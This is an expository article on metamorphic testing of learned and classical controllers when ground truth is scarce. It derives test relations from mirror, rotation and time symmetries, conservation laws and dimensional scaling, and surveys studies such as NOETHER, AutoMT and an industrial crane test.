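# Testing learned controllers with physics-based metamorphic relations when ground truth is scarce

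## How a controller can be tested without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again, and checks whether the output changed as predicted. The method began in ordinary software testing in the late 1990s. It suits controllers, the programs that steer drones, robot arms and fusion experiments, because physics provides many rules for how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, if a situation is mirrored, the correct action should be mirrored too.

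### Controllers and the shortage of right answers

A controller, often called a policy in machine learning, is a function that turns observations into actions. For example, a drone's controller takes in position, speed and tilt, and outputs motor commands. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, as short formulas with a few constants to tune. A learned controller is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of constants, which are learned from recorded data or through trial and error (called reinforcement learning). Nobody can tell from these constants what the network will do in a given situation, so testing matters a lot.

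The plant is the physical system that the controller acts on: the drone's frame, its motors and the air around it. Controller and plant form a closed loop, since each action changes the plant's state and the new state is the controller's next observation. An error in one action therefore affects later observations. If a drone tilts too little now, it will be in a different place a moment later, and its controller will receive an observation that it would otherwise never have received. The simplest tests avoid this by breaking the loop. They give the controller one recorded observation and examine the action it outputs, without applying that action to the plant.

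To grade that action, a tester needs ground truth, meaning the known correct output for that input. It can come from measurement, a trusted solver or an expert, but all three are limited. A real flight shows what happened after the drone's action, but not what would have happened after a better one. It also takes time and hardware, and the situations most worth testing, such as a gust next to a wall or a failing motor, are the ones nobody wants to stage. A solver that computes the best action from a detailed model may need minutes or hours for a single state, which is often the reason for training a fast network. Two expert pilots will correct the same drift differently. Even when a dataset already has labels, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a specification for testing AI systems, notes that its "ground truth" need not match the real-world value.

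In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test has passed or failed, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding that without ground truth. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, distinguish two cases, both of which occur with controllers: the oracle does not exist, or it exists but takes too many resources to use.

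Testers can usually recognize some failures without a label, such as a drone hitting a wall, but such crude oracles miss a lot. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) describe the usual check for a learned controller that moves a robot arm in response to natural-language instructions such as "pick the apple". After the run, a script checks whether the robot is holding the apple. Someone has to write a new script for each instruction, and a robot that knocks over a glass on the way still passes.

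*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) mentions two other ways to get an oracle: explicit safety properties and differential testing, which compares the program with another one built for the same job. Safety properties only catch behaviour bad enough to break a safety rule, and differential testing requires a comparable program. Metamorphic testing requires neither safety rules nor a comparable program, but the tester must know something about how the outputs should relate to each other.

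### From sines to a general rule

The standard teaching example is a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns 0.6442 for x = 0.7. Without a table or a second program, a tester can't tell whether that is right. But the identity sin(π − x) = sin(x) holds for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 0.7, about 2.4416, and gets 0.6401. The two outputs should be equal, but they differ in the third decimal place, which is far too much for rounding error. The tester now knows that the program has a fault, without knowing the sine of 0.7.

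The identity is a metamorphic relation: a rule stating how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a given way. The original 0.7 is the source input, and 2.4416 is the follow-up input. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing self-driving software, contains a general form that covers most of the relations in use. With f for the program, it reads

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)) for every x to which the relation applies.

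T is the transformation that turns the source input x into the follow-up input, and S is how the output should change as a result. For sin(π − x) = sin(x), T replaces x with π − x and S leaves the output unchanged. For sin(−x) = −sin(x), T flips the sign of the input and S flips the sign of the output. The general property, in which transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way, is called equivariance. The special case in which S leaves the output unchanged is called invariance.

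In practice it is convenient to compare the outputs in the same terms, so the tester undoes S on the follow-up output and sets the result beside the source output. This undoing step, S⁻¹, is the output map. Two real outputs will almost never agree to the last digit, so the tester also picks a tolerance ε, the largest mismatch that still counts as a pass:

|S⁻¹(f(T(x))) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

A larger mismatch, on an input where the relation does apply, is a violation.

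Some useful relations can't be written as equations. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives a looser definition, in which two inputs that stand in some relation r_i must produce outputs that stand in some relation r_o. This definition allows inequalities. In one of the five relations that Valle and colleagues define for robot arms, the tester moves the target object by a distance ‖Δp‖ and requires the robot's path to shift by at least α‖Δp‖ and at most β‖Δp‖. The lower bound catches a robot that ignores the move, the upper bound catches one that overreacts, and the tester can check both without knowing the correct path.

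### The mirrored drone

Suppose a drone hovers level and at rest in still air, 0.5 m to the left of its target. Its controller commands a tilt of 4° to the right, which will push the drone back towards the target. Whether 4° is correct depends on how fast the drone should return and how much overshoot is acceptable, and there may be no record of the correct tilt.

If the drone is built symmetrically, the physics of being 0.5 m too far to the right mirrors that of the first situation, so the controller should command 4° to the left. But when the tester feeds it the mirrored observation, it commands 2.5° to the left.

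In the notation above, with right as positive, the source input is −0.5 m and the source output is +4°. T flips the sign of the displacement, so the follow-up input is +0.5 m. S flips the sign of the tilt, so the follow-up output should be −4°, but the controller outputs −2.5°. The mismatch is 1.5°, which violates the relation if the tolerance is 0.5°. The test detects this without a label for the correct tilt.

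The mismatch does not show which command is wrong. Either 4° or 2.5° could be right, or both could be wrong. If exactly one tilt r is right for the first situation, and its mirror image is right for the second, the two errors, |4 − r| and |2.5 − r|, add up to at least 1.5°, so at least one command is wrong by 0.75° or more. This bound assumes a single right answer, and control problems often have several acceptable ones. In *Metamorphic testing*, Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018) promote the method on the grounds that a tester can know that a program is buggy without being able to tell whether a particular output is correct.

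The test also depends on the air being still. If a breeze blew from the right, the drone would need a steady 0.75° of right tilt just to stay in place. A symmetric controller that adds 3.25° of correction towards the target would then command 3.25 + 0.75 = 4° to the right in the first case and 3.25 − 0.75 = 2.5° to the left in the second. These are the same two commands as above, but here neither is a mistake. The error is in the test, because the tester mirrored the drone but not the wind.

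A controller can pass this test and still be wrong. One that always commands 0° satisfies the mirror relation, and so does one that tilts 4° away from the target on both sides, which will lose the drone. *Gimitest* states that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. The usual remedy is to add more relations, which can also come from physical principles other than mirror symmetry. A rule that the commanded tilt must point towards the target and grow with the displacement would catch both of these controllers.

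### Augmenting data to train, and augmenting data to test

Many engineers who have trained a neural network will find the mirrored drone familiar, because flipping recorded data is a common way to get more of it. Physics-based augmentation means making new inputs from recorded ones by applying transformations with a known physical effect. It is useful for both training and testing, but the reasoning behind the two uses is different.

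Suppose a recording shows a pilot tilting a drone 4° right when it is 0.5 m too far left. In training, mirroring this recording creates a second example, in which the drone is 0.5 m too far right and the action is a 4° tilt left. The training procedure adjusts the network until it reproduces both actions, which treats the pilot's choice as ground truth. If the pilot overcorrected, the mirrored example teaches the same mistake on the other side. Testing uses only the recorded observation, not the pilot's action. The tester compares the trained controller's output on that observation with its output on the mirrored version.

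Researchers have also used metamorphic relations to train networks, as in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The same relation can be used for both training and testing, but the test is then less useful. If a network has trained on thousands of mirrored pairs, passing the mirror test mostly confirms that the training worked, although a violation is still informative.

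*From Principles to Practice* uses metamorphic relations first to test a model and then to repair it, though the model interprets satellite images of farmland and is not a controller. The researchers checked four relations on 5,000 altered input pairs each. One relation required the output to change consistently with a standard vegetation index, and the original model violated it on 47.2% of pairs despite a strong ordinary accuracy score. The model failed two other relations, violating them on 18.3% and 21.4% of pairs, and passed the fourth with a violation rate of 9.1%, which was within the study's threshold. The researchers then trained the model on targeted augmented data to repair the two smaller failures and added a hard constraint on the output to repair the largest. The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8%.

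The first set of figures is good evidence that metamorphic relations can expose faults that don't show up in an accuracy score. The drop to 3.8% is harder to interpret, because a model forced to obey the vegetation rule will pass tests of that rule whatever the network has learned. A more consistent model is also not necessarily more accurate.

### From 1998 to the international standards

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They objected that testers study the tests that reveal errors but set aside those that pass, even though passed tests may still contain useful information. They proposed using the passed tests to build new ones that target errors the originals could have missed.

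One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, there is no practical way to check the answer. But if roads run both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, and if the route passes through b, the distances from a to b and from b to c must add up to the distance from a to c. In a test on a small network, these checks exposed a bug deliberately placed in the program.

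The method can also be useful where an oracle exists. In one example, a program correctly solves a system of three linear equations, which anyone can confirm by substituting the numbers back in. When the second and third equations are swapped, which cannot change the solution, the program reports that there is none. The bug was in how the program chose which equation to work with first, and the original order did not trigger it. The source output was right and the follow-up output was wrong, but establishing that required knowledge from outside the relation.

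*A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) dates the first application of metamorphic testing to machine learning to 2008, in work by Murphy and colleagues, and found that 11 of the 35 testing techniques it covered were metamorphic. It also reports a distinction between two kinds of relation. Some are necessary properties of the algorithm, so a violation means that the code has a fault. Others describe only what users expect, and a model can violate them even when its code is correct. Relations for learned controllers are often of the second kind. For example, the drone's network may violate a relation because its training data contained more leftward drift than rightward, even if the training software has no bugs.

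Work on driving systems extended the method to networks that output control commands. *DeepTest* (2017) altered road images by changing the weather and lighting, blurring them and shifting them slightly, and required the predicted steering angle to stay about the same. A car can safely tolerate small variations in steering, so a strict relation raises false alarms, but a loose one misses faults. *DeepTest* therefore allowed a squared deviation of up to λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, for an adjustable factor λ. Computing that error requires recorded steering angles, so the test still needs labels. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative network to produce more realistic weather. The relations in both papers mostly concern appearance (the road still bends the same way in the rain) and use little physics of motion.

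*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) credits Lindvall and colleagues with a simulation framework that tests autonomous drones under geometric and environmental variations, an approach similar to the mirrored drone. Valle and colleagues tested learned robot controllers with 9,320 pairs of source and follow-up tests, all in simulation.

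By then the method had reached the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a set of guidelines on testing AI-based systems, names the oracle problem as the main challenge in the field and has a section on metamorphic testing. A year later the general standard for test techniques, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), listed it alongside established techniques such as boundary value analysis and random testing. The two documents seem to classify it in contradictory ways. In the 2020 guidelines, the expected results are "not based on the specification" and come from earlier actual results, while the 2021 standard lists metamorphic testing as a specification-based technique. Both descriptions fit the drone example. The figure of 4° to the left came from the controller's own earlier output, but the requirement that left and right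 should match came from how a symmetric drone ought to behave in still air.

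## Deriving relations from physical principles

Physics describes how a drone moves in response to commands, while a metamorphic relation for a controller concerns which commands it gives. If a symmetric drone in still air receives mirrored motor commands, it flies a mirrored path, whether the commands are good or bad. Concluding that a good controller should mirror its commands requires a further argument.

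### From the plant to the controller

The argument uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of control problems. At each step the plant is in a state s, the controller chooses an action a, and the plant moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The controller receives a reward r(s, a), which is negative if the step is penalized. A reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected discounted total reward that any controller can achieve starting from s, and an optimal policy achieves this value from every state.

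Let g be a reversible transformation, such as mirroring, that turns each state s into gs and each action a into ga. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, a paper on mirror symmetry in reinforcement learning, give two conditions for g to be a symmetry of the problem:

r(gs, ga) = r(s, a)

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

The reward condition concerns the task, and the probability condition concerns the plant. A drone that has to keep its target in view of a camera on its left side may have symmetric flight dynamics, but its task is not symmetric, so its controller need not mirror its commands. The mirrored action must also be available, so the relation does not apply to a drone with one weak motor.

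If both conditions hold, V*(gs) = V*(s). Nitschke and Talebi (2026), in *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL*, prove a result of this kind using value iteration, a procedure that starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly looks one step further ahead:

V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ]

Every value starts at zero, so s and gs start with the same value. Suppose that after k rounds, every state still has the same value as its mirror image. In the next round, the procedure tries every action in gs. Each is the mirror image ga of some action a in s. It earns the same reward as a does in s and leads with the same probabilities to mirrored next states, which by assumption have the same values as the originals. The best total is therefore the same for gs as for s. The two values are equal after every round, and the values converge to V*, so V*(gs) = V*(s).

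The same comparison, made one action at a time, shows that a is a best action in s exactly when ga is a best action in gs. A controller can therefore mirror its choices without losing anything. Under standard conditions (bounded rewards, and a best action in every state), some optimal policy satisfies

π(gs) = gπ(s),

which is a metamorphic relation, with g as both the input transformation and the expected change in the output.

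When several actions tie for best, an optimal policy can break the symmetry. Consider a pendulum that hangs straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller has to build up a swing, and starting to the left is as good as starting to the right. A policy that always starts to the left is optimal but violates the mirror relation. The hanging pendulum is its own mirror image, so a fixed command satisfies the relation only if it is its own mirror image too. The only such command is zero torque, which leaves the pendulum hanging. An optimal policy that respects the symmetry therefore has to choose its direction at random.

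Zhen and colleagues claim only that "there exists" an equivariant optimal policy. Nitschke and Talebi write as if each task had only one optimal policy. If every state has a single best action, they are right, and any violation of equivariance shows that the controller is not optimal. Few learned controllers are exactly optimal, which is one reason to use a tolerance.

### Mirrors, rotations and shifts

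Mirror symmetry is the easiest principle to spot, but mirroring an observation correctly takes care. Zhen and colleagues list how each kind of quantity changes. If R flips the component perpendicular to the mirror, a velocity or force x becomes Rx, an angular velocity x becomes −Rx, and scalars such as time or temperature stay the same. For a drone mirrored left to right, the sideways velocity flips, while the forward and vertical velocities don't. The roll and yaw rates flip, but the pitch rate doesn't, because a drone tipping forward still tips forward in the mirror. A tester who treated angular velocity like ordinary velocity would get the signs of all three rates wrong and could report violations by a perfect controller.

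Zhen and colleagues' main example is a cart that balances a pole. If the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity all change sign, the force on the cart should too. For a walking robot, the tester must also swap the readings and commands of the left and right legs. They contrast these transformations with randomly rescaling the readings or adding random noise to them, which can produce data that no longer match the plant's behavior.

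Rotation works in the same way. Nitschke and Talebi study a point robot that starts at the centre of a circle and moves to a goal z on its edge. The best action from position s is a step α(z − s), where α is the step size. If the robot and the goal both rotate about the centre, the action should rotate with them:

π(gs, gz) = gπ(s, z)

With α = 0.1 and a goal at (1, 0), the first step is (0.1, 0). A quarter turn moves the goal to (0, 1), so the first step should be (0, 0.1). For a drone, gravity limits the relation to rotations about the vertical axis. How the output should change also depends on the coordinates, since a command to fly north has to rotate, but a command to fly forward stays the same if the drone has turned too.

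In Nitschke and Talebi's experiment, a controller trained with a common learning method reached only goals near its training goals, even though the task is the same in every direction. This suggests that networks don't reliably learn such symmetries by themselves, so rotation tests could find real faults. Nitschke and Talebi did not run any rotation tests.

A shift in time gives a relation if neither the plant nor the task depends on the clock:

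π(s, t + Δ) = π(s, t)

If every observation arrives an hour later, every command should come an hour later and otherwise be identical. A controller that sees only the current state satisfies this relation automatically, so the relation is useful for testing controllers that have a clock input or a memory. A deadline breaks the relation, since a drone with ten seconds left to reach its target may rightly fly more aggressively than one with a minute left. This exception matters in practice because many learned controllers train in episodes of fixed length. A draining battery also breaks the relation, unless the charge is part of the state.

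Shifts in space are similar. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2021) shows how a tester can derive them, along with other relations, directly from an equation. The program in the paper, which is not a controller, calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface from the sea level at each point of a grid. In the equation, the water's velocity is the slope of the sea surface times G/F, where G is the strength of gravity and F measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Multiplying G and F by the same constant therefore doesn't change the result. Stretching the sea level and both horizontal axes by the same factor doesn't change it either, because all the slopes stay the same. The total energy also stays the same if the tester swaps the axes, reverses one of them, or slides all the data along the grid so that whatever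 leaves at one edge comes back in at the other.

Hiremath and colleagues applied these relations to a version of the program that does not treat the grid as wrapping around. Only the two sliding relations exposed the fault. This test covered a single known fault on randomly generated data, but in this case using relations from more than one principle helped. The sliding relations hold only if the sea itself wraps around, so a correct program for a basin with coasts would violate them.

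### Conservation laws

Emmy Noether showed in 1918 that, for a broad class of physical systems, each continuous symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity. Momentum is conserved because the laws of motion are the same everywhere, and energy is conserved because they are the same at all times. Symmetries are usually more useful than conservation laws for testing a controller, because a conservation law holds however badly the controller acts.

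For example, a satellite can turn by spinning an internal wheel the other way. Without outside torques,

Jω + h = constant,

where J is the body's moment of inertia, ω is its rate of turn and h is the wheel's angular momentum. If the satellite starts and ends at rest, the wheel must finish at the speed at which it started, after a 30° turn and after a 60° turn alike. A simulated flight that breaks this rule reveals an error in the simulator, even if the controller steered terribly.

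Testers can use conservation of angular momentum to check a controller that plans a whole manoeuvre in advance. If the planned wheel torques are τ₁, τ₂ and so on, each lasting Δt, then Σ τₖΔt must be zero for both turns, because any other total would leave the satellite rotating at the end. Testers can also apply conservation laws to learned models of a plant, since a neural network's predictions don't necessarily obey them.

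### Scaling a pendulum

Dimensional analysis, in particular the Buckingham π theorem, gives relations between plants of different sizes. A physical relationship among n quantities with d independent units, such as those of mass, length and time, usually reduces to one among n − d dimensionless numbers. Two plants with the same values for all these numbers behave identically apart from scale. Engineers rely on this when they test small models in wind tunnels.

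Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applies the theorem to controllers. One of the examples is a pendulum without friction whose motor has limited torque, and which the controller must swing up and balance:

ml²θ̈ = mgl sin θ + τ

Here m is the mass, l is the length, g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle from upright and τ is the motor's torque. Dividing by mgl, and measuring time in units of √(l/g), gives

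θ″ = sin θ + τ/(mgl),

where θ″ is the angular acceleration in the new units. The mass, length and gravity now appear only in the ratio τ/(mgl). If the length rises from 1 m to 4 m, all torques must therefore be 4 times as large to have the same effect. The motion takes √4 = 2 times as long, so angular velocities halve. For any scale factor λ, the relation for the controller is

π(θ, θ̇/√λ, λl) = λ π(θ, θ̇, l).

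With a mass of 1 kg and g = 10 m/s², a source input and its follow-up could look like this:

| Quantity | 1 m pendulum | 4 m pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from upright | 0.2 rad | 0.2 rad |
| Angular velocity | 0.5 rad/s | 0.25 rad/s |
| Commanded torque | −4 N·m | −16 N·m |
| Torque limit | 5 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Control interval | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |

The task has to scale as well. Girard's controllers minimize a cost, the total of q²θ² + τ² over time, where q sets how much a tilt matters compared with torque. Since q has the units of a torque, it must also become 4 times as large. The cost of every motion then rises by a factor of 32, with 16 coming from the squared torques and 2 from the longer time. The symmetry argument above assumed that the costs were equal, which is no longer true, but multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change which action is best.

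The torque limit is easy to overlook. If it stays at 5 N·m, the long pendulum's controller can't command 16 N·m, and even its smaller commands may have to change. The limit is half of gravity's maximum torque on the short pendulum (10 N·m), but only an eighth of it on the long one (40 N·m). Because the motor is weaker relative to gravity, it needs more swings to get the long pendulum up, so the best command at a given angle may point the other way.

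The control interval matters for a similar reason. A controller that updates every 0.02 s on both pendulums makes twice as many updates per swing on the long one. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) includes the simulator's time step among the quantities that shape a policy, along with the torque limit, cost weights and episode duration.

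Finally, the controller must receive the length as an input. A network given only the angle and angular velocity produces the same torque for 0.2 rad and 0.25 rad/s whether the pendulum is 1 m or 4 m long. The correct torques differ, so a violation would show only that the network was not given the length. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) develops controllers that scale correctly with length, mass and gravity, but only if these are observable.

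There is good evidence that optimal pendulum controllers scale this way. Girard separately computed controllers for three tasks on each of three pendulums: a standard one, one twice as long and one twice as heavy. For each task, the three controllers were the same after conversion to pure numbers, apart from small numerical differences. The controllers were lookup tables computed by an optimization program, not trained networks.

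Pascoa and colleagues trained a network in simulation to control a pendulum with a mass of 1.07 kg and a length of 0.37 m, then rescaled its inputs and outputs to control real pendulums with other masses and lengths. In two of the new set-ups, they kept the torque limit at about 41% of gravity's largest torque, as in the original. They report that the rescaled network worked as well in these two as in the original. Where this ratio did not match, performance was no longer guaranteed, but the rescaled network still performed better than the unchanged one. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot whose body length they varied separately from its leg length.

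These experiments support the physics behind the test. Because the rescaling forced the network to obey the relation, the experiments don't show how often an ordinary learned controller would fail the test.

The ratios don't always have to match exactly. Girard found that the torque limit hardly affects the best controller when it is more than about 10 times q, because the objective then penalizes large torques too heavily for them to be worth using. A tester could then leave the limit unscaled. When the limit is below about a tenth of q, the best controller nearly always applies full torque in one direction or the other, and the exact value of q stops mattering. These thresholds are rough estimates for this one pendulum. Friction would add another ratio that has to match.

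### Monotone responses, labels and reference points

The relations derived above all predict the follow-up output exactly. A monotone relation predicts only its direction:

if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

The earlier rule that a drone's tilt should grow with its distance from the target is of this kind, provided the drone is at rest. The tester doesn't need to know the drone's mass or motor strength, which is a big advantage when the physics is uncertain. The test is weaker, though, since a controller that always tilts far too much can pass.

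Monotone relations also tend to hold only within a limited region. Near upright, a pendulum that leans further needs more torque to bring it back. But if the 1 m pendulum is at rest more than 30° from upright, its motor can't lift it directly, because the torque from gravity exceeds the motor's 5 N·m limit. The best command may then be to push the pendulum the other way to build up a swing. A tester who applied the relation at 40° could wrongly fail a controller that does this.

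Two other kinds of relation look similar. If the plant is linear, the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the separate responses. This requirement is much stricter and is most useful for comparing whole runs. Relations between easier and harder situations concern how well the controller performs rather than which command it gives.

The remaining source of relations is that some features of an observation are arbitrary. Someone had to choose where a map has its origin, but that choice should not affect how a drone flies. If s is the drone's position, z is its target and c is any shift of the origin, then

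π(s + c, z + c) = π(s, z).

The numbering of identical machines is arbitrary too. If a single controller π flies a swarm of identical drones, renumbering the drones should renumber their commands and change nothing else, so π(Ps) = Pπ(s) for any reordering P. Similarly, 0.2 rad and 0.2 + 2π ≈ 6.48 rad are the same pendulum position, but a network that receives the raw number may well respond to them differently. Charvet and colleagues avoid this by representing the angle by its sine and cosine.

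These relations are among the safest because they need no knowledge of masses, forces or friction. The tester only has to check that the label is arbitrary. Moving a drone and its target by 3 m is more than a change of origin if a nearby wall stays where it was, and renumbering the drones changes the problem if drone number 1 is the leader that the others follow. Some controllers also pass by design. A network that receives only the difference z − s gets the same input after the shift, so the test provides no information about it.

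### NOETHER: from equations to families of relations

Each relation above depends on someone noticing a principle, which is easy to miss. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach. An expert first describes the mathematics behind a type of program, sorting it into eight kinds of structure. An algorithm then derives a family of metamorphic relations from each kind that is present. The name refers to Noether's theorem only as an analogy, since the method is also meant to derive rules from an underlying structure instead of collecting them one at a time.

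| Structure | What the relation requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Transforming the input transforms the output to match | Rotating a symmetric reactor core by a quarter turn |
| Order | Raising an input moves the output in a known direction | More neutron absorption weakens the chain reaction |
| Self-adjointness | Exchanging two roles leaves a result unchanged | A source and a detector of neutrons |
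| Time reversal | Running the motion backwards retraces it | Neutrons that never collide |
| Limits | Refining a calculation makes it converge at a known rate | Halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter |
| Qualitative dynamics | A curve keeps its characteristic shape | The temporary dip in reactivity after a reactor shuts down |
| Method comparison | A better method is at least as accurate as a worse one | Two ways of calculating how fuel changes over time |
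| Relational equivalence | Rewriting an expression leaves its result unchanged | Filtering database tables before or after joining them |

The most detailed application is to programs that solve the Boltzmann transport equation, which describes how neutrons move through a reactor. These programs simulate the reactor but do not control it. Seven of the eight structures are present, all except relational equivalence. Li and colleagues compared the resulting seven families with a catalogue of five they had earlier compiled by hand from 84 relations. NOETHER reproduced three of the five, defined the other two more precisely, and added two that the catalogue lacked, based on self-adjointness and time reversal.

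The self-adjointness relation shows how this can produce something testable. A program can calculate a detector's reading by following neutrons forwards from the source, which gives a neutron distribution φ. It can also work backwards from the detector, which gives φ†. If S describes the source and S† the detector, both calculations should give the same reading:

|⟨φ†, S⟩ − ⟨φ, S†⟩| ≤ ε

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two quantities and adding up over all positions, directions and energies.

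The principles behind the two new families are already in reactor-physics textbooks, so the families are not discoveries. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they included these two structures in their list partly because of reactor physics. The approach seems more useful when the equation changes. Many reactor programs use a simpler equation that treats neutrons as diffusing, like heat. Diffusion can't run backwards, so the time-reversal family no longer applies, and a tester knows this before writing any tests.

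The paper also proves a closure theorem about Translate, the step of the algorithm that turns a property of one structure into a relation. According to the theorem, every relation that Translate can produce from a single structure belongs to exactly one of the families, given a fixed order of priority for relations that could belong to several. Li and colleagues concede that this is true "by construction". The theorem is a useful check that the algorithm drops nothing, but it does not mean that the families contain every valid relation.

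The paper gives two counterexamples from pressurized water reactors. Both concern the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Reactivity is 1 − 1/k, and engineers measure it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths.

One counterexample involves control rods, which absorb neutrons. The worth of a group of rods is the amount by which inserting it lowers the reactivity. Suppose group A is worth 900 pcm alone and group B is worth 800 pcm alone. Inserting both might lower the reactivity by only 1,550 pcm rather than 1,700, because A has already removed many of the neutrons that B would have absorbed. According to Li and colleagues, the discrepancy for neighbouring groups is typically 50 to 500 pcm. A correct simulator must reproduce this discrepancy, so a valid relation is that the combined worth of suitable groups differs from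 the sum of their individual worths by more than 5 pcm. Translate can't produce this relation, because it can require a program to respect a structure such as a symmetry or an ordering but can't require that additivity fails.

The other involves water temperature and boron. The water in these reactors slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going, and carries dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. Warmer water is less dense, so it slows neutrons less well, which lowers the reactivity. It also leaves less boron in the core, which raises the reactivity. This second effect grows with the boron concentration, so the effect of temperature depends on how much boron there is. Li and colleagues give a typical strength for this interaction of 0.02 to 0.04 pcm per degree Fahrenheit per part per million of boron. At 0.03, warming the water by 10 °F lowers the reactivity by about 300 pcm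 more if the boron concentration is 1,000 parts per million lower. Testing this takes four runs, with two temperatures at each of two boron levels. Translate handles changes in only one direction at a time, so it can produce a rule for temperature or a rule for boron, but not one for how they interact.

Li and colleagues identify five extensions that Translate would need to derive these relations, and leave open whether the theorem would still hold with them. One of the five seems questionable. They argue that k is the wrong type of quantity for Translate because it is a property of the whole equation and not an ordinary output, but their own list of derived relations includes the rule that more absorption lowers k.

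A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues chose the eight structures by hand, based on the kinds of program they had studied. They call the list a hypothesis and name several kinds of mathematics that it probably misses. An expert must also describe each new type of program before the algorithm can start. For a learned controller, this requires good equations for the plant and the task.

The experiments are small, and none involves a controller. In one, Li and colleagues planted 20 faults in a small neural network that recognizes three-dimensional shapes. Five NOETHER relations caught 7 of the faults, five relations from GPT-4 caught 2, and five from earlier papers caught none. However, five of NOETHER's seven catches were of a fault type that the researchers had included because one of NOETHER's relations targets it. Without those five, NOETHER and GPT-4 are tied at two each. In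 another experiment, NOETHER caught 26 of 62 small faults in eight short Java programs, while GenMorph, a tool that evolves relations by trial and error, caught 40.

A further experiment used six of the Java programs, which should satisfy f(λx) = λf(x), meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Li and colleagues predicted that this relation would catch almost none of the planted faults because most of them preserve scaling, and it caught 2 of 44. For example, a program that should compute the midpoint (a + b)/2 but computes (a − b)/2 still doubles its output when a and b double. Neither the mirror test nor the pendulum relation can detect a controller that gets every sign wrong.

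## Generating follow-up inputs and checking that the relation applies

A relation that holds in general can still raise a false alarm on a particular input, as it did for the drone in the breeze. Much of the work in a metamorphic test goes into avoiding these false alarms.

### The procedure

A test that starts from a recorded state has seven steps:

1. Pick a state x from a log, along with anything else the controller uses at that moment, such as its memory of earlier observations.
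2. Check that the relation applies to x on this plant. If it doesn't, or the log can't settle the question, skip x and note why.
3. Compute the follow-up input T(x), and check that the plant could actually be in that state.
4. Run the controller on both x and T(x).
5. Apply the output map S⁻¹ to the follow-up output.
6. Compare the mismatch with the tolerance ε.
7. Record the verdict, together with both inputs, both outputs and the tolerance.

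Step 4 runs the controller on x instead of using the logged action, which may have come from a pilot or an older version of the software. If the controller adds random noise to its actions, the tester should switch the noise off. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs doesn't help with a mirror test. If the noise adds 0.3° of right tilt to both actions, the output map turns the second 0.3° into left tilt, so a perfectly symmetric controller shows a mismatch of 0.6°.

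One source input can have several follow-ups. *Gimitest* describes applying the same transformation repeatedly, which gives x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on. Repeated turns of 10° give 35 different follow-ups, but mirroring gives only one because mirroring again restores the original.

Checking that a relation applies is easy to neglect. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations for testing self-driving software. One relation required a car to slow down when the tester added a 50 km/h sign to the scene. An expert reviewer strongly disagreed, since a car already driving below 50 km/h has no reason to slow down. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appeared, which is wrong if the car is standing still. Both relations become usable with a precondition on the car's speed, and AutoMT selects source scenes accordingly.

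### Starting from a crane's logs

*A Two-phase Metamorphic Approach for Testing Industrial Control Systems* (Sudheerbabu, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), a study with the engineering company ABB, illustrates the first three steps in practice. The study tested a non-learned program that locates a load hanging from a crane. A camera sends the program the coordinates of up to 26 bright spots. Three are markers on the frame that holds the load, and the others are reflections from water, snow or dust. The program has to pick out the markers, and if it can't do so consistently, the crane may end up in an unsafe state.

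The relation is that adding reflections should not change which markers the program picks:

f(Xₛ) = f(Xₛ ∪ Xₙ),

where Xₛ is the set of true markers and Xₙ the set of added reflections. For source inputs, the researchers took log entries that contained only three spots, all correctly identified. They checked that the load had not moved further between entries than it could have, then ran the program on every entry again to confirm its answer. This left 625 source inputs. Since the correct markers were known for each, they were also known for every follow-up, so the relation turned a small set of labelled cases into a very large one.

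In the first phase, the researchers added between 1 and 23 reflections at random positions, repeating this ten times for each combination of source input and number of reflections. Of the resulting 143,750 tests, 135 failed. The program picked the wrong spots in 39 of them and found no markers in the other 96. Many of these failures involved reflections that happened to form the same pattern as the true markers.

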